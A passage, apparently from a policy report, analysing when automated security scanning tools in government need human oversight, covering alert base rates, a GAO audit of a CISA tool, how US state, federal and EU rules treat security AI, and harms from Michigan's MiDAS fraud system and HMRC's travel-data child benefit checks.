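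Machine learning is most useful for attacks that nobody has described yet. A model learns from past activity what is normal for each account or machine, and flags activity that differs. Suppose an accountant usually logs in from Ohio at nine and opens about thirty files a day. If her account downloads 8,000 files at three in the morning from another country, the software raises an alert. Someone may have stolen her password, or she may be travelling and preparing for an audit. An analyst can phone her to find out, and so, like the call screeners in Allegheny County, can get information that the software lacks.

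Other software then ranks the alerts, using rules or a model to estimate how likely each one is to be real and how much harm it could do. Analysts start with the highest-scoring alerts, and some tools block a connection or isolate a machine automatically. If nobody opens the alerts at the bottom of the list, the software has in effect dismissed them.

### Why most alerts are false

Analysts cannot read everything. In an invented example, an agency's monitoring software examines 10 million events a day, such as log-ins, connections and opened files, of which 100 are malicious. The software detects 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

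The software correctly flags 99 malicious events (100 × 0.99) and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones (9,999,900 × 0.001). The agency therefore gets about 10,100 alerts a day, of which about 1 per cent are real. At five minutes each, they take 842 hours to check. An analyst who spends six hours a day on alerts can check 72, so the agency needs about 140 analysts on duty every day. Attacks also happen at weekends, so the agency would have to employ nearly 200 analysts working five-day weeks.

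Stefan Axelsson set out the general argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious, and in this example it is 1 in 100,000. When attacks are this rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than there are attacks to find. Axelsson concluded that what limits an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, more than its ability to recognise attacks. Perfect detection would give the invented agency just one more real alert a day, while fewer false alarms would change everything:

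| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Analysts on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,100 | 1% | 140 |
| 0.01% | about 1,100 | 9% | 15 |
| 0.001% | about 200 | 50% | 3 |

The table assumes that detection stays at 99 per cent, which is optimistic because software that needs stronger evidence before it raises an alert usually misses more attacks. If cutting false alarms to 0.01 per cent reduced detection to 90 per cent, the agency would need only 15 analysts but would miss ten malicious events a day instead of one.

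The example exaggerates the workload in one respect, because false alarms tend to come in groups. A badly configured backup program might cause 3,000 alerts, and an analyst who has looked at five of them can reasonably dismiss the rest. Many attacks also involve several events, so the software may miss one and still catch the intruder. But investigating a real attack can take days, far longer than five minutes.

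Hiring 140 analysts would not guarantee careful checking either. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time, so she would appear highly accurate to management. Even diligent analysts would see only the events that the software flagged. To approve every result, people would also have to confirm that the other 9.99 million events were harmless. Even at one second each, which is too little time for anyone to judge a network connection, that would take more than 460 people.

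### When CISA's staff checked every report

CISA had this problem with its own Automated Indicator Sharing service, which passes information about threats between government bodies, companies and foreign partners in real time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the case in *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024). The shared information can contain personal data. For example, a report on a fraudulent email might include the recipient's name and address.

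CISA's software searches the reports for names, email addresses, identification numbers and similar details, and flags some reports for an analyst. Before CISA shares a flagged report, the analyst removes any personal data not directly related to the threat. The analyst must use some judgment, because the law lets CISA share personal data that is directly related, and an attacker's email address may be the most useful part of a report.

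At first, staff checked every report in which the software found possible personal data, but there were too many to keep up with. CISA then changed the rules so that the software sends analysts only reports with more than one type of personal data in a single field. Under those rules, a report whose only personal data is a victim's email address would not go to an analyst.

GAO judged that CISA had fully implemented GAO's recommended practice on human supervision, because CISA had considered how much human involvement was appropriate and written procedures for it. That judgment is fair, but the supervision depends on how well the rule selects reports, and CISA had little evidence about how well the tool worked. It had documented that changes to the rules reduced false alarms, but not how it tested the tool before deployment, and its one relevant performance test came after the 2018 version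 was in use.

CISA fully implemented four of the 11 practices GAO examined, and five others to varying degrees. It did not implement the other two, which were to document where the data used to develop the tool came from and to assess whether that data was reliable. Officials thought the data might have included invented names, emails and Social Security numbers, but the people involved had left and CISA kept records for only three years. CISA measured how often the tool flagged reports correctly but not whether it got them out faster, which was a main reason for automating the check.

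Regularly checking a random sample of the reports that analysts no longer see would help measure how much personal data the tool now misses, which the drop in false alarms does not show. CISA ran tests with artificial data, and its privacy office reviewed how the agency handles personal data, but CISA's monitoring plan did not specifically cover this tool. DHS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to add monitoring specific to the tool.

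GAO also found that DHS was unsure which of its security tools used AI. The department's 2022 inventory listed two AI systems for cybersecurity, this one and a tool that scored threat reports. In July 2023, after several interviews with the auditors, CISA staff said that the scoring tool was not AI, but it was still in the public inventory that November.

### What people can do instead

People cannot approve each result of a security scan, but they can tune the tools, sample the results and investigate the serious ones.

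Tuning means changing thresholds, rewriting bad signatures and telling the software to ignore activity that staff know is harmless. It probably saves more time than any other human work in the process, because one good change can prevent thousands of false alarms. A bad change can also do more damage than a mistake about a single alert. If an analyst tells the software to ignore a backup program that often triggers false alarms, an attacker who takes over that program may go unnoticed for months. Staff should therefore record each exemption and periodically check whether the agency still needs it.

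Checking a random sample of alerts helps staff see which rules to tune. In the invented agency, three analysts could check 200 random alerts a day. They would find only about two real attacks but would soon learn which rules cause most of the false alarms. Random sampling is almost useless for finding attacks that the software misses. If the software misses one malicious event a day and staff check 1,000 unflagged events a day, they should expect to find a missed one about once every 27 years. A better method is to stage harmless attacks and see whether the software raises an alert.

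A person's time on a single case is best spent investigating it. An analyst who suspects a stolen password can call the account's owner, check other machines for the same intruder and work out what they took. This may occupy a whole team for a week, and the agency can spare those analysts only if they are not also approving 10,000 alerts a day.

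## Why do the rules leave security scanning out?

Most rules on human oversight leave security scanning out because they are meant to protect people from harmful decisions, and scanning a server doesn't involve a decision about a person. California lists the excluded tools, New York bases coverage on whether a tool affects anyone, and the EU separates cybersecurity from physical safety. M-25-21, the US federal memo, has no exclusion for security tools, so a scanner is exempt only if it falls outside the memo's general definition of high-impact AI.

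### California lists the tools

California Government Code *Section 11546.45.5* (2024) requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk "automated decision systems" in state agencies. It defines an automated decision system as software whose output, such as a score, guides or replaces an official's discretion and "materially impacts natural persons". The definition excludes any "spam email filter, firewall, antivirus software, identity and access management tools", along with calculators and databases.

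Only an automated decision system can be high-risk, so a tool on this list can never be high-risk, whatever an agency uses it for. The section doesn't require a person to review any decision. The exclusion does deprive the public of information, because excluded tools are left out of the inventory, which must describe what each system decides, how the agency limits its errors and bias, and what research has found about whether it works.

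The list does not name vulnerability scanners, intrusion detectors or software that ranks alerts. A scanner that looks for missing updates hardly needs to be on it, because it has no material impact on anyone. The list matters more for tools that the general definition might otherwise cover. Access-management software, for example, checks who is logging in and what they may open, and a refusal affects that person immediately. OMB, by contrast, presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for controlling access to the computer systems people use to claim benefits. The same log-in check could therefore count as high-impact in a federal benefits office but be left out of the inventory in a Californian one.

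### New York asks whom the tool affects

*Section 501* of the New York State Technology Law (2025) exempts "any tool that relates only to internal management affairs", such as one that pays bills or buys stationery, if it does "not materially affect the rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare of any individual" in the state. The section doesn't name any security tools.

A county that scans its servers for missing updates would probably be exempt. The scan falls within the general definition because it helps a person decide what to fix, but maintaining the county's own computers is an internal matter, and a list of missing updates doesn't change anyone's benefits. The county has to make this argument, whereas a California agency can point to the word "firewall" in its state's rules.

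The two laws differ more over a firewall that blocks everyone abroad from a benefits website, including a resident trying to meet a deadline. California's exclusion would still apply, but New York's probably would not, because the firewall no longer relates only to internal management and could cause the resident to lose her benefit.

### M-25-21 has no exemption to claim

M-25-21's seven practices don't apply to a federal security scanner if it isn't AI, if its output isn't a principal basis for a decision or action, or if that decision or action has no significant effect on anything OMB protects.

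Many scanners aren't AI under OMB's definition, because they only use human-written rules to compare version numbers with a list of flaws. The memo also applies only to a product's AI functions. If an antivirus program matches files against known fingerprints and uses a trained model to spot new viruses, the memo covers only the model.

Such a model may well fall under the rest of the definition, since OMB protects critical infrastructure and "information marked as sensitive or classified". Suppose a model monitors a database of files marked sensitive and cuts off any account that behaves oddly. Nobody reviews the decision before the account loses access, so the model's output is the only basis for the action.

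It is less clear whether the action has a significant effect on the files. A wrong block keeps staff from information they need, and a thief whom the model misses may copy the whole database, though the agency could argue that stopping a download leaves the files unchanged. OMB's description of AI risk includes cases where software "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action". The better reading is that this model is high-impact. The agency would have a good argument that it was not high-impact if it only alerted an analyst, who investigated and then decided whether to cut off the account.

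OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact covers few security tools. It includes safety-critical functions of infrastructure, and "active defense" that could seriously injure people. A program that disables an attacking computer might qualify if that computer could belong to a hospital. The list also includes the security of government facilities, which seems to mean buildings. The presumption therefore covers an AI system that decides who may enter a data centre, but not one that filters the centre's network traffic.

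Even if a security model is high-impact, OMB's requirement of "suitable" oversight doesn't mean a person must approve each block. The agency would still have to test and monitor the model, which seems reasonable for software that can lock staff out of sensitive files. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, so it excludes some of the government's most closely guarded networks.

### The EU separates cybersecurity from safety

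The AI Act's high-risk uses include "safety components" of critical infrastructure, which here means digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The EU AI Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical damage, or protect people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to run. A fire alarm in a cloud computing centre is an example. Under the same recital, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components".

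Recitals belong to the Act's preamble and aren't binding, so the Commission's interpretation matters. In paragraph 187 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission concludes that an AI system without a direct safety role cannot be a safety component of critical infrastructure. It gives four examples of systems used solely for cybersecurity:

- a honeypot, or decoy system that attracts attackers, which identifies and neutralises threats in real time
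- technology that engages with possible attackers to learn how they work
- a system that helps detect unauthorised access, so that customers hear about it before anyone misuses their password
- a system that detects suspicious email addresses and identifies stolen data

The exclusion covers even the honeypot, which acts against threats as well as reporting them. The Commission does not make the exclusion depend on a person approving or watching the honeypot's actions.

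Paragraph 187 is worded too broadly. The Commission writes that a system without a direct safety role cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2), but that article covers all eight areas of Annex III, including employment and public benefits. Recital 55 concerns only infrastructure, so a security tool that also evaluated employees should still fall under the employment rules.

The exclusion in Recital 55 matters mainly to public bodies that run infrastructure such as waterworks, power grids or data centres. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system falls under the infrastructure heading only if an EU country has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity". An ordinary ministry's office network isn't one of the listed kinds of infrastructure anyway.

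### Two ways to watch a power grid

The Commission's electricity examples show how fine the distinction can be.

| What the AI system does | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | High-risk | It supports critical functions of the grid |
| Detects anomalies in network traffic and alerts security staff to intrusions | Not high-risk | It is solely for cybersecurity and is independent of the systems that control the grid |
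| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, for example to plan improvements | Not high-risk | It only adds to the information available for decisions |

The grid-stability and cybersecurity systems might use almost the same model. Both learn what is normal, flag what isn't, and leave the response to people. The Commission distinguishes them by the consequences of an error. An error in the grid-stability system may lead operators to overload a line or shut down the wrong part of the grid. If the cybersecurity system is wrong, security staff waste an hour or miss an intruder, who would still have to get into the controls to cause a blackout.

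This distinction is sensible as long as the cybersecurity system is independent of the controls. If it could disconnect a substation's controller whenever it suspected an attack, a false alarm might disrupt the power supply. The Commission judges linked systems together, so the combination could well be high-risk.

The last two examples are harder to reconcile with the first, because they also detect problems on the grid and help operators decide what to do. The Commission's reasons refer to the operator's role, although paragraph 70 makes human involvement irrelevant to classification. A grid company could probably describe the same system to fit either category.

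The treatment of intruders is also inconsistent. Under paragraph 185, a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties is not a safety component, which would be another reason to exclude software that keeps out hackers. Yet the Commission classes AI cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk. Physical intruders and hackers are both third parties, and either might cause a blackout.

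### Security AI inside a regulated product

Recital 55 does not exempt security AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and radio equipment. The European Commission notes in its draft section on these products that the exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. Outside critical infrastructure, an AI component meant for cybersecurity can be a safety component if its failure, including missed threats and false alarms, could endanger people or property. A component whose failure could cause only financial loss or inconvenience does not qualify.

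For example, a wireless insulin pump might use a model to block suspicious commands. If the model blocked a genuine command, the patient could miss a dose. The model could therefore be a safety component, and it would be high-risk if EU law also required a third-party assessment of the pump before sale.

Before the European Union amended the AI Act, Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported that a Commission document indicated AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices would be high-risk. The document was about the Radio Equipment Directive, the law on products that use radio waves.

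The July 2026 amendments probably narrow this. The European Union added a paragraph under which a product does not meet the assessment condition if it needs third-party assessment only because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. An office router whose security model could fail without hurting anyone should therefore fall outside the high-risk class, while the insulin pump might not. An agency that buys connected equipment can't assume a component is exempt just because the supplier calls it cybersecurity.

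### Excluding by name or by effect

As introduced, the State of New Mexico's *New Mexico AI Act* (2025) excluded antivirus, anti-malware, firewall and cybersecurity technologies from its high-risk class "unless the technologies make or are a substantial factor in making a consequential decision". The bill's consequential decisions included those on jobs, housing, health care and education.

The exclusion had no legal effect because it exempted only tools that the bill already left out. Under the bill, a system was high-risk only if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The exclusion's practical value would have been to reassure people who run firewalls.

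The New Mexico Legislature's later *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (2025) has no "unless" clause, so its list would have had real effect. The substitute also extended the bill's duties to public entities and excluded all anti-fraud technology, including tools that use facial recognition, which the original had not excluded. A program sold as anti-fraud software could have been the main reason a family was refused public housing without counting as high-risk.

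Neither version became law. The committee recommended the substitute, but on 25 February 2025 the House postponed action on the bill indefinitely, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| Text | What takes a security tool out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California Government Code | Its name is on the list | The agency's actual use of it is irrelevant |
| New York State Technology Law | It is internal and affects nobody materially | Each agency judges its own tools |
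| M-25-21 | It fails the general definition | Agencies may read the same clause differently |
| EU recital 55 | It is solely for cybersecurity | It can be hard to separate from physical safety |
| New Mexico bill, as introduced | Its name is on the list and it plays no substantial part in a consequential decision | The general definition already had this result |
| New Mexico substitute | Its name is on the list | Suppliers can choose a convenient name |

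Excluding tools by name saves a lot of work. An agency with 300 security products could sort most of them in an afternoon, and an auditor could check the result. But the risk depends on how an agency uses a product, and the name only describes what the supplier sells. A list of names also goes out of date. California's list has an obvious place for an antivirus program but not for an AI agent that looks for flaws, writes a patch and installs it.

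Excluding tools based on their effects addresses the risk directly, but the agency has to judge its own software, as it does under M-25-21, and has an interest in being lenient. A named list is probably most useful as a presumption. An agency could then exclude an ordinary firewall without a written justification, but the presumption would no longer apply once the firewall affected someone's benefits. The first version of the New Mexico bill came close to this, although its drafters could have achieved the same result without the list.

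### The reasons for leaving scanning out

The best argument for leaving security scanning out is that it doesn't judge people. A claimant may want to explain why her income fell, and can reasonably expect an official to listen. If a scanner wrongly reports that a laptop is missing an update, a technician wastes some time, but no one is denied a chance to explain themselves.

Security scanning also produces so many alerts that requiring a person to approve each one would be pointless, because reviewers would sign off on them with very little review.

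Delay also matters. A day's wait for an official to check a benefits refusal may be hard on the claimant, but it is often better than a wrong refusal. If a security tool waits a day for permission to isolate an infected computer, however, the infection may spread to the rest of the network, which is the harm the tool is meant to prevent.

Most security actions are also easy to undo. Staff can release a quarantined file or reconnect a laptop within minutes. Canada's directive uses similar reasoning for decisions about people.

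Several AI rules also require agencies to publish inventories, and a detailed account of how an agency detects intruders would help intruders. Both versions of the New Mexico bill let developers withhold information if disclosing it would create a security risk for them. But an agency can keep such details secret and still be required to test the tool.

### The case against a blanket exclusion

Volume and speed are good reasons not to have a person approve each result, but they don't justify skipping testing, training or record-keeping. A blanket exclusion removes all of these requirements. Software that acts thousands of times a day without approval needs better testing than software with an official reading every output, because an error will recur many times before anyone notices.

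GAO audited CISA's tool for finding personal data in threat reports and found that CISA had no record of how it tested the tool before deployment. If the tool had been exempt from AI rules merely because it was for cybersecurity, there might have been less pressure to find that out.

Security tools also face opponents who want them to fail. OMB lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the sources of AI risk, meaning that somebody deliberately induces a system to misclassify an input. Fraudsters sometimes do this to benefits software, but attackers routinely try to deceive security tools, so it would be strange to exempt those tools from testing.

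The argument from reversibility also has limits. A technician can reconnect an emergency call centre within ten minutes, but can't undo the calls it missed. A single product may list missing updates, isolate laptops and lock accounts. An exclusion that names the product covers all three tasks, even though the reasons for excluding the first do not automatically extend to the others.

Agencies might reply that their security teams already test these tools, and that a second set of AI paperwork would take analysts away from real attacks. This is a strong objection to requiring a full impact assessment for every antivirus program, but a weaker one for tools that act by themselves, because ordinary security rules may not cover the same risks. For example, CISA's scanning directive sets how often and how thoroughly agencies must scan, but doesn't limit how often a tool may wrongly block someone.

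The rules are right not to require human approval of each scan result, but an exclusion should depend on what a tool does and end when the tool starts doing something else. New York's test comes closer to this than California's list.

### Security rules still apply

Agencies must still manage their security even where the rules don't require human approval. OMB requires them to keep complying with more general federal policies, which M-25-21 does not replace. OMB also told agencies to update their cybersecurity policies where necessary, including those on continuous monitoring and authorising information systems. In large agencies, the boards that govern AI must include officials responsible for cybersecurity.

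The same is true in the EU. A security tool that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class must still comply with data protection law if it handles personal data, and almost any tool that reads log-ins or emails does.

For civilian federal agencies, CISA's directives set stricter requirements for scanning than any of the AI rules. An agency that goes a year without scanning a server violates CISA's order on scanning intervals, even if no AI rule requires a person to review the results.

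## When does a security tool decide something about a person?

A security tool decides something about a person when its output takes away something that person would otherwise have, such as a payment, a job or access to a benefits account. The same alert can be a technical matter in one office and a decision about somebody's income in another, depending on how the agency uses it.

### From a log entry to a missed deadline

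Suppose a claimant must get her income form to a federal benefits agency by midnight on Friday. On Thursday evening, she logs in to the agency's website on a borrowed phone from her sister's house in another state.

| Step | What happens | What changes for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The server logs the time, the device and the network address | Nothing |
| 2. Score | A model trained on past log-ins rates this one 94 out of 100 for strangeness | Nothing |
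| 3. Flag | The threshold is 90, so the software raises an alert | Nothing |
| 4. Lock | The software locks the account and texts a code to a number she gave up last year | She can't file the form |
| 5. Deadline | The benefits system records that no form arrived | She is in default |
| 6. Refusal | An official stops the benefit because she did not file | She loses the money |

The log-in really was unusual, and a thief with her password would have looked much the same.

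The technical finding becomes a decision about a person at step 4, though the agency might place the decision at step 6, because that is when it sends the claimant a formal letter she can appeal. Before step 4, the agency has only a description of a log-in, which could be wrong without harming her. The official who stops the benefit sees only that a form is missing. The lock is in the security team's records, so he could review her file carefully and still find nothing wrong.

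Under category (m), OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it controls access to the computer systems people use to claim benefits, "through biometrics or other means". OMB gives signature matching as an example of other means. The log-in model also checks whether a user is who she claims to be, so the category should cover it. The use also meets M-25-21's general test, because the model's score was the only basis for the lock. A fixed rule that locked out every unfamiliar device would harm her in the same way, but it would fall outside the memo because it isn't AI.

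OMB doesn't require anyone to approve the lock in advance. When appropriate, the agency must give her a timely human review and a chance to appeal, through a process that avoids unnecessary burdens. A help desk that unlocks accounts within two working days wouldn't reach her until Monday. To be timely, the review has to happen before her deadline, or the agency has to accept the form late. The security team should also note the lock in her benefits file so the official at step 6 knows.

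In the EU, the detector would probably fall outside the AI Act's entry on public benefits because it doesn't assess her eligibility. Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply if the lock affects her significantly enough by causing her to lose the benefit.

### From a mismatch to an accusation

Category (m) also includes detecting fraud against government services and deciding penalties related to benefits. Fraud software works much like an intrusion detector, since both look for unusual records. But an intrusion alert is about an account or a machine, while a finding of fraud means that a person lied. A mismatch between two records may reveal an overpayment, but not what the claimant intended.

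The AI Act treats fraud software differently depending on where an organisation uses it. Its entry on credit scoring exempts AI that detects financial fraud, but its entry on public benefits does not. The same program could therefore fall outside the credit entry when a bank uses it to spot suspicious loan applications, but be high-risk when a benefits office uses it on claims.

### Michigan's MiDAS

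Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated fraud as an anomaly that software could detect and punish. The agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

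In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", which are fixed rules that the agency had written. A fully automatic case went through five steps:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what the claimant had declared, and flagged any discrepancy.
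2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If she didn't answer in time, it found that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpayment and a penalty of up to four times as much.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, it intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency then took money from her wages.

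MiDAS had no way of determining intent, so it inferred intent from silence. The questionnaire didn't warn claimants that silence would count as fraud.

The agency's consultant, CSG, had advised it to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But under CSG's plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to contradict the system. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on claimants, though that hesitation may have been the agency's best safeguard against false accusations.

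Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case after her former employer reported that she had left her job voluntarily. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She said she never saw the questionnaire, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

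It was not always clear whether a person had decided a case. The agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But her file showed the case moving through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., under a label that marked automatic changes. Even when staff decided a case, they could use the same logic trees as the software.

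The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its old cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for findings that claimants had not appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
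| An investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these add up to about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70 per cent of the total. The fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 involved 49,910 people. The 93 per cent error rate often reported for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of the computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received too much money but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had therefore often detected a real discrepancy but misclassified it as fraud. Michigan used the tool to impose penalties, whereas a security team could have used such a tool to decide which files to open.

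Cases with an investigator had about half the reversal rate of cases without one. This may overstate how much the investigators helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even with an investigator, 44 per cent of cases were reversed, which is a terrible rate for accusations of fraud. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to the averaging of quarterly wages. Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake.

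The litigation lasted nearly nine years. In 2017 the state settled a federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings. Michigan also passed a law that forbids findings of fraud based only on discrepancies a computer has identified.

Claimants brought a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process if state law gave them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). That October the state agreed to settle for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. By then, Carr writes, claimants had lost homes and cars and gone bankrupt. The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets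 the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. About 8,100 people qualified, out of about 40,000 whom the computer had accused, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Cahoo and others also sued the contractors and agency staff in federal court. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

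M-25-21 would not cover Robodebt's formula or a federal copy of MiDAS, because people wrote all the rules in both.

### Watching employees

Suppose the agency uses the log-in detector on its own staff. If the security team locks an employee's account for an hour while someone calls her, she loses an hour's work. If the team also sends her manager a monthly score based on her alerts, the agency is using the detector to judge her.

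OMB's category (n) covers AI that helps determine the terms of federal employment, and it expressly includes "recommending disciplinary action". A tool can therefore still fall in the category when a personnel officer makes the final decision.

The AI Act's employment entry covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets "and" as "or", so the entry covers systematic monitoring even if it doesn't affect anybody's pay. Behaviour includes how likely someone is to follow workplace rules, and the Commission gives "employee risk profiling" as an example. But paragraph 277 excludes systems that an employer uses "exclusively" to protect its property and other assets, or for health or safety.

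Software that looks for employees who might steal data fits both descriptions because it profiles employees to protect assets. Whether it is excluded therefore depends on the word "exclusively". An agency should keep the exclusion if it uses an alert only to stop a download, but lose it if it puts the software's scores into annual appraisals.

A tool that catches an employee copying secret files is harder to classify if the agency then dismisses her. If any disciplinary consequence ended the exclusion, almost no tool for detecting theft would qualify. Although the draft doesn't settle this, a sensible reading would let the agency act on what its investigators found, but not on the tool's score itself.

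Whether a tool is high-risk can also depend on who receives its alerts. Under paragraph 278, a tool that warns an employee she is about to send information to the wrong person is not high-risk if it alerts only her and does not push her to work faster. This exclusion no longer applies if the tool also alerts her manager.

### Doors and filters

Category (g) covers access control and security at government facilities. OMB doesn't distinguish between staff and visitors, although the consequences can be very different. If a face scanner fails to match an employee, she can ask a colleague to vouch for her, but a visitor whom it turns away from an immigration office may miss the interview on which his case depends. The visitor's review has to happen at the door, and a guard who can check his passport and let him in is probably enough.

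Category (i) covers blocking, removing, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech, which is broadly speech that the US Constitution protects from government interference. Removing an infected attachment is a decision about a file. But suppose an agency invites emails about a proposed regulation, and its spam filter discards 6,000 of them because they share three paragraphs from a campaign group's website. The filter has removed 6,000 people's comments, even if the agency has changed nothing since buying the software. If a trained model selected those emails, category (i) should apply.

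An appeal is little use against such a filter, because the senders don't know their messages disappeared. The agency would have to look through the discarded messages itself before the consultation closed. California excludes spam filters by name, with no exception for this case.

### When an agency reuses the output

The table shows how the classification of one log-in detector, assuming it uses a trained model, could change with its use.

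| What the agency does with the output | Under M-25-21 | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts an analyst, who investigates odd staff log-ins | Probably not high-impact | Not high-risk if its only purpose is to protect assets |
| Locks claimants out of a benefits website | Presumed high-impact, category (m) | Probably not high-risk |
| Scores employees for their managers | Presumed high-impact, category (n) | High-risk |
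| Flags claimants who log in from abroad as possible fraudsters | Presumed high-impact, category (m) | High-risk |

OMB counts a significant change in an AI system's context, scope or purpose as a "significant modification". The impact assessment for a high-impact system must provide for reassessment after such a change. But a detector that began as an internal security tool may have no impact assessment to update, so somebody has to notice the new use. The fraud team that receives the alerts may not know that the security team chose a low threshold because it could dismiss a false alarm in five minutes.

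An agency that buys a tool to protect its assets and then uses it to appraise staff may also take on the provider's duties under the AI Act, just as a personnel office might if it set up a chatbot to sift CVs.

Data can move from one purpose to another in the same way, as in a recent British case. Airlines and other carriers send the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, details of passengers before they travel. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays child benefit, normally only to UK residents. It arranged for the Home Office to match the travel data against its records and identify claimants who seemed to have left the UK for more than 12 weeks. The Home Office warned that the data alone could not establish where anyone lived, since it includes people who booked a trip and never went. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*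 (2026) describes what followed.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, but the experienced staff were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments as soon as it opened each one.

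Sharna Vincent, from north-east England, was one of the people affected. She had booked a holiday in Portugal in October 2023 but was too ill to go. Two years later, she told The Detail (*Calls for inquiry*), HMRC wrote that she had left the country and that it was stopping her child benefit. She told the helpline that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, but "they weren't interested". The employment check would probably have cleared her before HMRC stopped any payments. The pilot might not have flagged her, because it covered only the previous 12 months. The expanded scheme went back five years, and HMRC noticed this change only after the scheme had started.

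The check would not have helped Jessica Paine, a self-employed lecturer who also lost her payments over a trip she never took, because those tax records don't cover self-employed people. She sent HMRC her bank statements and medical records to prove that she had stayed.

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that by late July 2026 HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 claimants were eligible and about 9,300, or 39 per cent, were not. A network analyst would be very pleased with a detector whose alerts were right 39 per cent of the time, but in the child benefit checks the other 61 per cent were families who lost money they were entitled to, at least for a while. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people investigated were eligible. Some residents had flown out and come home through Ireland, crossing the land border, so no airline had a record of their return.

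HMRC estimates the savings at about £60 million, and the National Audit Office thinks HMRC should keep trying such methods. But the board that approved the data sharing was responsible mainly for its legality and for data protection, and HMRC did not have to tell the board or the Home Office that it had moved the check. At a workshop, staff decided to move it without formally assessing how that would affect claimants.

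HMRC restored the early employment check when it restarted the scheme in March 2026, and now gives people a month to reply before it suspends payments. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed under the new process, the claimant was ineligible. By April it had paid 51 people from the earlier round a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each.

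## Which security actions should wait for a person's approval?

An agency should make a security tool wait for a person's approval when a wrong action would disrupt many people or be hard to undo, unless an attacker could do more harm during the wait. A tool rarely needs approval to look for weaknesses, and it can usually cut a single laptop off the network by itself. A person should almost always decide whether to shut down a service the public relies on.

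### Looking and acting

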